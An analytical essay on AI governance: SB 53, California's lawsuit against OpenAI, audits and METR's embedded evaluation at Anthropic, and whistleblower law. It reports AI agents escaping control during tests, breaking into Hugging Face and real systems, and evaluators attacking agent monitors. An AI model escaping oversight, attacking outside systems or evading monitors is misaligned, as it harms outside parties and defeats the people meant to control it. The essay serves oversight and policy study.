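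State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to change as threats evolve. The Office of Emergency Services added that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Hundreds of trivial reports could indeed make a serious one easy to miss, but a law about catastrophic risk ought to cover hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

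Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It proposed covering conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face breach but not the false police tip or an attack by agents against OpenAI's own computers. Such an attack may be the earliest warning that a developer is losing control.

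OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced the state's next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices about its law to influence AI governance across the United States and abroad.

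### California's suit against OpenAI

Other officials pressed OpenAI for information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

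On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough oversight, which made the July attack foreseeable.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
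- It assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies.
- It admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Even if that is correct, some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but nobody outside the company can judge that without at least a short description of each.

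OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to deal with misaligned models since July, including through detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He said the company had also created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour and would keep working with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a version of the statement in which OpenAI also says it notified the affected organizations.

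The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and seeks penalties under those laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is much older than SB 53 and covers many kinds of misleading statements, whether or not an incident meets SB 53's narrow definition. Private groups can also sue under it, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits relied on the Unfair Competition Law in their suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

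Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who relied on one. Still, such an order would probably affect OpenAI's conduct more than the fines.

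### Deadlines and penalties on a short horizon

The reporting deadlines are short enough to matter to someone who expects decisive AI within two or three years, since fifteen days is about 2% of two years. But the deadlines are counted only from when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and report fewer. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, which OpenAI's proposed amendment would have added.

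Information reaches the public more slowly. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of incidents without company names, starting in 2027 at the earliest. Someone who believed in January 2026 that decisive AI was two years away would wait at least half that time for the first summary, and would not learn from it which company to distrust.

Reports on new models come out sooner but leave no time for a response before release. SB 53 lets a company publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model. If the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, customers were already using a model with missing safeguards by the time anyone outside OpenAI could object. Requiring publication two weeks before release would let critics object while the company could still add the safeguards. The requirement would delay companies somewhat and make them announce products to their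 rivals in advance.

Penalties take even longer. Bonta filed suit 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. That is fast for such a case, but it is already about a sixth of a two-year horizon, and a trial and appeals could easily take the rest. With a three-year delay and an even chance of detection, SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty would deter a violation only if it gained the company less than about $313,000 at a 10% yearly risk of the end, or $54,000 at a 50% risk. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so neither sum is likely to influence a decision about a release.

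A lawsuit can have effects before judgment, however. A judge can order a company to change its conduct while the case continues, and each side can demand documents from the other. The testimony about OpenAI's safety committee came out this way. For people who think time is short, what California's suit makes public in its first year may matter more than any fine imposed when the case ends.

### Secrecy and selective disclosure

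Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers, and test results can reveal valuable research. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, because readers know that something is missing and an investigator may later be able to see it. But the company initially decides what counts as a trade secret, and most readers will never be able to check its decision.

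Governments can be secretive too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models before wider release, and the administration kept the framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards the government applies. If those standards are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has met them.

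Selective disclosure is harder to fix. A company that looks for incidents and publishes them gives journalists and prosecutors material to use against it, while a rival that discloses less may seem safer than it is. For this reason, Pusateri's complaint that California singled out OpenAI has some merit, although the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding most of its incidents. If every developer had to publish the same kinds of incidents within the same period, disclosure would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

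A long report can also comply with the law while making important information hard to find. In the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, readers had to reach page 29 to learn that these safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A company could start every report with a one-page table listing each threshold, whether the model reached it, which safeguards the framework then required and whether they were in place on the day of release.

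Incident reports could start with two numbers that a company publishes each month: how many times it lost control of an agent, and how many of those incidents affected someone outside the company. These numbers would give attackers no useful details and reveal no trade secrets. If OpenAI had published them from the spring of 2026, people would have had a reason to ask questions before its agents reached Hugging Face.

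## External audits and evaluators placed inside companies

A company could lower its published count of runaway agents by looking less hard for them, and outsiders can't check the count without seeing the logs behind it. An external auditor can ask for those logs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments of AI fall well short of this because the assessors see only public documents and products. Developers who share more usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

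### What an audit consists of

Suppose a developer says that its monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to copy the model's weights to an outside computer. An audit of that statement needs:

1. A claim precise enough to be wrong. "Our monitors catch at least 95% of attempts" will do, but "our monitoring is robust" won't.
2. A standard that says how high the catch rate must be and how to measure it.
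3. Access to the real monitors, so that the auditor can make its own attempts and read the logs. An auditor who sees only the developer's summary can check the reasoning but has to take the facts on trust.
4. An auditor who neither gains nor loses by the answer.
5. Publication of the result, with enough evidence for readers to judge it.
6. A consequence if the monitors fail, such as a delayed release or a repair by a fixed date.

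Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor takes for granted. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a closer look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so even in a good audit in 2026 the auditors assume that the developer is basically honest.

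The paper also recommends that auditors examine a company's internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal test, so an audit limited to released products would have missed the danger.

Audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as models and the software around them change. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once any assumption stops being true. This matters a great deal on a short horizon, because someone who expects decisive AI in two years would see only two yearly audits before then, and the first would be out of date for most of that time.

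Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they also ask for rules that would constrain auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

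### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a two-year randomized trial (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) in Gujarat, India, where the more polluting industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

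The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

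Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors had caught at most about one violator in eight. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

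Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports therefore came mainly from the incentives, so replacing the auditors with more honest people would not have addressed the main cause.

A small model shows why the changes worked. Let V be the value of a client to the auditor, w the amount by which a bad report raises the chance of losing that client, r the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Honest reporting pays when

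**r · L ≥ w · V**.

Suppose a client is worth $10 million to an auditor, and an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor an expected $3 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor $60 million to keep it honest. If repeat measurements raise that chance to 50%, a $6 million loss is enough. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would instead bring the expected cost of honesty close to zero.

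An auditor who thinks little time is left has less to gain from keeping a client, but also less to fear from being exposed years later for a bad audit. Rechecking audits promptly addresses the weaker fear of exposure.

AI companies could copy the rechecks fairly easily. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random tenth of the first one's tests within a month. Assigning evaluators at random is harder, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model and their staff tend to know one another. The trial also introduced all its changes together, so AI companies can't learn from it which ones they could leave out.

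The biggest difference between Gujarat's pollution audits and AI audits is that Gujarat had a legal limit and an instrument that measured particulates, so two engineers who disagreed could measure again. The regulator could also punish violators severely, which probably explains why the worst polluters responded most. An honest auditor of AI may have no agreed measure to apply and no authority to report to that can act on the findings.

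### How evaluators came to work inside Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees, and called on governments to make other frontier developers admit them too.

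On 18 September, Anthropic named the large consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

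Accenture's independence is doubtful. Anthropic will pay it directly for the work, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. It deserves credit for being open about this. But Anthropic is still choosing and paying its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic to protect.

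METR's arrangement is better on this point because METR takes no payment from Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The post also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator and mentioned early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent outside auditors or evaluators.

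Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

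Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms on publication. Anthropic gave up any veto over reports by METR, an outside assessor, but kept the right to redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

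METR's two main publications on Anthropic that autumn came out under different terms.

| | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Block publication or remove any part |
| AI research assessment, 5 November | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 staff interviews | Remove any non-public information |
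| Embedded access, announced 15 October | Internal tools, on nearly the same footing as Anthropic's own risk staff | Remove material in narrow, predefined categories |

METR started the research assessment in August, a month before Anthropic promised embedded access. This may explain why the redaction right was much broader than the one Anthropic announced. METR's next few reports will be a better test of the narrower terms in Anthropic's announcement.

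In August, having to assemble complete records for an outside evaluator led Anthropic to discover a security incident it had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models did, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

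METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also successfully. These exercises come closest to the imaginary audit of monitoring, because the testers could actively try to evade the monitors and the companies could fix the flaws this exposed.

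Giving an evaluator access to a company's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public computer systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works on the company's laptops at least has less reason to keep secrets on its own machines.

### The October review

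Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used eight claims to argue that the danger from misaligned models was low. The first was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others were that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access announced five days earlier. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.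 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had the power to suppress the serious criticism in METR's review, but it removed nothing and allowed METR to publish. METR made small changes to the wording and method after hearing the company's comments, but didn't change its conclusions.

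The veto still weakened the commitment device. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed, so readers could learn little from the absence of a bad report. Giving up the veto in the new terms was an improvement, even though Anthropic had not used it this time.

Reviewers who read an unredacted report can also base their judgments on evidence the public can't see. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

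### The November assessment

In its second project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer affects how long any safety conclusion stays valid. If METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, faster progress would make that conclusion outdated sooner.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

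The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

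Those figures alone make a fairly weak case for a doubling, but METR had stronger evidence that it could not publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it had been free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival developers speed up. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

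Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could help every rival do the same and leave less time for safety work everywhere. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given one served. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers who want to know how much time is left need that analysis more than almost anything else in the report.

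METR's access clearly affected its opinion. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes its conclusion more credible than if it had confirmed what the team already thought. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times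 as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was true of the central estimate but left out Anthropic's doubts, and few readers of the public version could have noticed the omission.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but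 had no part in the assessment and read only the redacted public version, concluded from it that Anthropic had now crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. In its prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

METR's audit served its purpose by reporting that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for automated research. But even if METR is right, under version 3.0 of the policy, crossing that threshold obliged Anthropic only to work toward the goals in its own safety roadmap.

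An earlier review did lead to a correction. In May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review that took them into account, alongside the original so readers could see what had changed. METR also promised a further review if the final text differed in ways that mattered. This is a reasonable procedure for a badly argued report. But while Anthropic had to improve the argument, nothing suggests that it had to change how it used the model in the meantime.

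### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, raising several objections of unequal strength. The essay appeared in mid-September, before METR had begun to produce reports from its access.

Gyges starts with personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges argues that under such a rule METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. METR could answer much of this objection by following Gyges's suggestion to pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

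The financial objection is weaker. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates these would be worth millions of dollars. METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyze data for the assessment, and it would lose little income if Anthropic stopped providing them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof. In August, a month before the essay appeared, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, which should make it less dependent on any one source.

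METR's size is a more serious problem. Gyges cites about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. In a company that large, six people can follow only a few important questions closely, as the research assessment did, and they will usually depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them where to look. An evaluator of this size could extend its reach by examining a few randomly chosen teams or training runs each month without notice, so that no team could count on being left alone.

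The last objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement, is arguably the most important, though Gyges treats it as the least. In the auditor's inequality, V for METR is continued access, and Anthropic alone decides how much a bad report puts that at risk. METR has probably not softened its conclusions so far. It has called one risk report inadequate, doubted another, and told the public that a threshold may have been crossed when Anthropic had said otherwise. But none of these findings required Anthropic to withdraw a product or stop a training run. Nobody knows how either side would behave if one did, which is when an outside check would matter most.

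METR's work with other companies gives it some protection. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four took part. An evaluator with several hosts can keep working if it loses one, and a company that threw METR out would look worse if its rivals still worked with it.

Gyges also calls the comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie", which is too strong, because Amodei cited banking as a precedent for placing outsiders among employees and never wrote that METR would have a regulator's powers. But the comparison does make the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and they can call on the government to punish it. METR can detect a broken promise and tell people about it. In the penalty formula, METR raises the chance of detection and shortens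 the delay, but customers, journalists and officials determine the size of the penalty.

### Auditing without a settled standard

Cotra raises a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, one that would remain even if METR were large, independent and impossible to remove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so on this view it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

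Many of the eight claims in Anthropic's risk report use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Two careful evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether "somewhat likely" is right, and repeating a measurement would not settle it. Even the numerical threshold for accelerated research leaves plenty of room for argument when reasonable methods give answers between 1.1 and 2.9.

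This argument is a stronger objection to redaction than to evaluation. Readers can rely on an accountant's signature on a company's books because they know which rules the accountant applied. An AI evaluator who judges that risk is low has no such rules to apply, so Cotra wants the evidence published. Anthropic's November redactions kept the most important evidence from being published.

Evaluators could already check some claims through an ordinary audit. They could confirm whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, or whether OpenAI's monitoring covers the training runs the company says it covers. A competent outsider could answer these yes-or-no questions from the logs. Evaluators could certify such facts separately and present their views on the overall danger as expert opinion, so that readers don't give both the same weight.

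### Taking the choice away from companies

METR's access to Anthropic depends entirely on Anthropic's consent. Two proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a standards body put forward by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, aim to make outside access compulsory or to put it beyond the companies' control. The Gujarat trial suggests that any such scheme should specify who assigns the evaluator, who pays, who repeats a sample of the work, and who can act on a bad result. A law that required an audit but let each company hire its own auditor would recreate the system under which Gujarat's auditors missed most of the violations.

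Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit board that inspects the accounting firms of American listed companies. This private body could move faster than a government agency, but the government would have final approval of its standards. The body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. In the auditor's inequality, this raises both the chance of exposure and the auditor's loss from it. The body could also start writing the standards whose absence worries Cotra, although it could not write good ones before the science exists.

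Their other proposals rely on existing incentives and might take effect sooner. Governments could refuse to buy frontier AI from developers that have not passed an audit, with the strictest requirements for defence and health. They could also make developers that sell to them carry insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI, which would give insurers a reason to ask for their own audits. Legal protection for evaluators who follow accepted practice would make it harder for a company to threaten them with a lawsuit over an unwelcome finding.

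Redacted evidence needs a separate solution. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a shortened version of a sensitive report and give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows about the acceleration. A subpoena could work without Anthropic's agreement, but members of Congress are not well placed to interpret the data, and a leak would do the damage that Anthropic says it wants to avoid. It would be better for a government institute with technical staff and secure offices to read the evidence first. The institute could then give the public a second opinion on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion.

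Companies could fix the payment problem without waiting for a law. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation with Accenture. If it paid that money to an independent trustee who chose the evaluators and set their fees, Anthropic would spend no more than planned but could no longer reward lenient evaluators.

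## Whistleblower channels and the freedom to warn

The six METR employees who work inside Anthropic depend largely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them where to look. An engineer who built a monitoring system knows which training runs it covers, and a researcher who skipped a promised test knows it was never run. A whistleblower is an insider who reports a danger or a breach to someone who might act on it. Managers who expect such reports have less hope of breaking a promise in secret.

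### How insiders raise the chance of detection

Suppose that n employees know about a breach and that each has the same independent chance, p, of reporting it. The chance q that at least one of them speaks is

**q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**.

If ten people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting, q, the chance of detection, is about 40%. If fifty people know, it is about 92%. If the company then punishes somebody for speaking and everyone else becomes half as likely to report, the chance of detection falls to about 22% with ten people and 72% with fifty. In the penalty formula, the drop from 40% to 22% weakens deterrence as much as cutting the fine by 44%.

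A company can also lower q by telling fewer people. This is hard to object to, because limiting who knows a secret is a standard defence against spies. Real employees don't decide independently. Each may assume that a colleague will speak, or they may all keep quiet because they believe their company has to win the race.

### The path of a concern

An engineer might discover that the monitoring her company promised doesn't cover a large training run. She would normally tell her manager first, which is the fastest route because the manager might fix the gap the same afternoon. But the manager may also have a deadline to meet and so be reluctant to act.

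*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since replayed the breach through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That would have been plenty of time to switch the agents off, but because the monitors are new, the replay doesn't prove that heeding the two employees would have prevented the attack.

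If her manager does nothing, the engineer can use an internal hotline. But even an anonymous report nearly identifies her if only three people know about the gap. She could try the board, but it would probably ask the managers whether she was right.

A regulator is harder for managers to influence, but the engineer may find that nobody has broken a law. If the company promised the monitoring only in a blog post, a state official may have no power to act. Members of Congress can ask questions about anything, but a letter from individual members doesn't compel an answer. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who led the October letter, had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic in August to explain their security lapses. Both replied with some information, but Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had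 been as open as he had asked.

The remaining channel is the press. A journalist can reach the public within days, but usually can't check a technical claim without documents, and confidentiality agreements forbid sharing them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, slightly overstates companies' control in concluding that they alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents, since Reuters and other outsiders uncovered several of the 2026 incidents. But outsiders can find only what leaves a trace outside the company, and an unmonitored training run would not.

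### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. For many departing employees, this equity was most of what they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He thought he was giving up about $1.7 million, which he said was roughly 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would do that, and a company that relies on such terms only needs most departing employees to sign.

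Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, the threat could still silence people. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI answered that its policy protected their right to report.

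*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter, followed on 4 June 2024. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because it covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

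1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

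Companies moved furthest on the first promise. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism. It said it was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern. OpenAI, which had announced an anonymous hotline that March, published its policy on raising concerns in October. The fourth promise is much more demanding, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed.

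### What the law protects

California's SB 53 was the first American law written to protect people who report catastrophic risks from AI. The European Union has its own reporting channel, and a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | EU channel and Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
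| Status | In force since January 2026 | Channel open since November 2025, protection from retaliation since August 2026 | Still a proposal |
| Who it protects | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
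| Who may receive the report | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | The company, national authorities and the AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people inside the company |
| Telling the public | No protection | Protected in some circumstances | No protection |

SB 53 addresses part of the complaint in the *Right to Warn* letter by letting employees report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. Employees can also report violations of the company's published safety framework, so the imaginary engineer could report her company if it promised the monitoring there and failed to provide it. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief their directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. In court,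 once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

But the definition of a protected employee is narrow. The engineer qualifies only if her job includes managing this kind of risk. An accountant or product designer who came across the same gap would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would cover them if they reported what they reasonably believed was a violation, but not if they reported a danger that broke no law.

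European law gives more protection to people who go public. It protects them if they first reported to an authority and got no suitable response, normally within three months, or if they had good reason to believe the public was in imminent danger. This resembles the fourth promise in the *Right to Warn* letter. But the law covers only reports of breaches of European law, and would give an employee in San Francisco little practical protection against an American employer.

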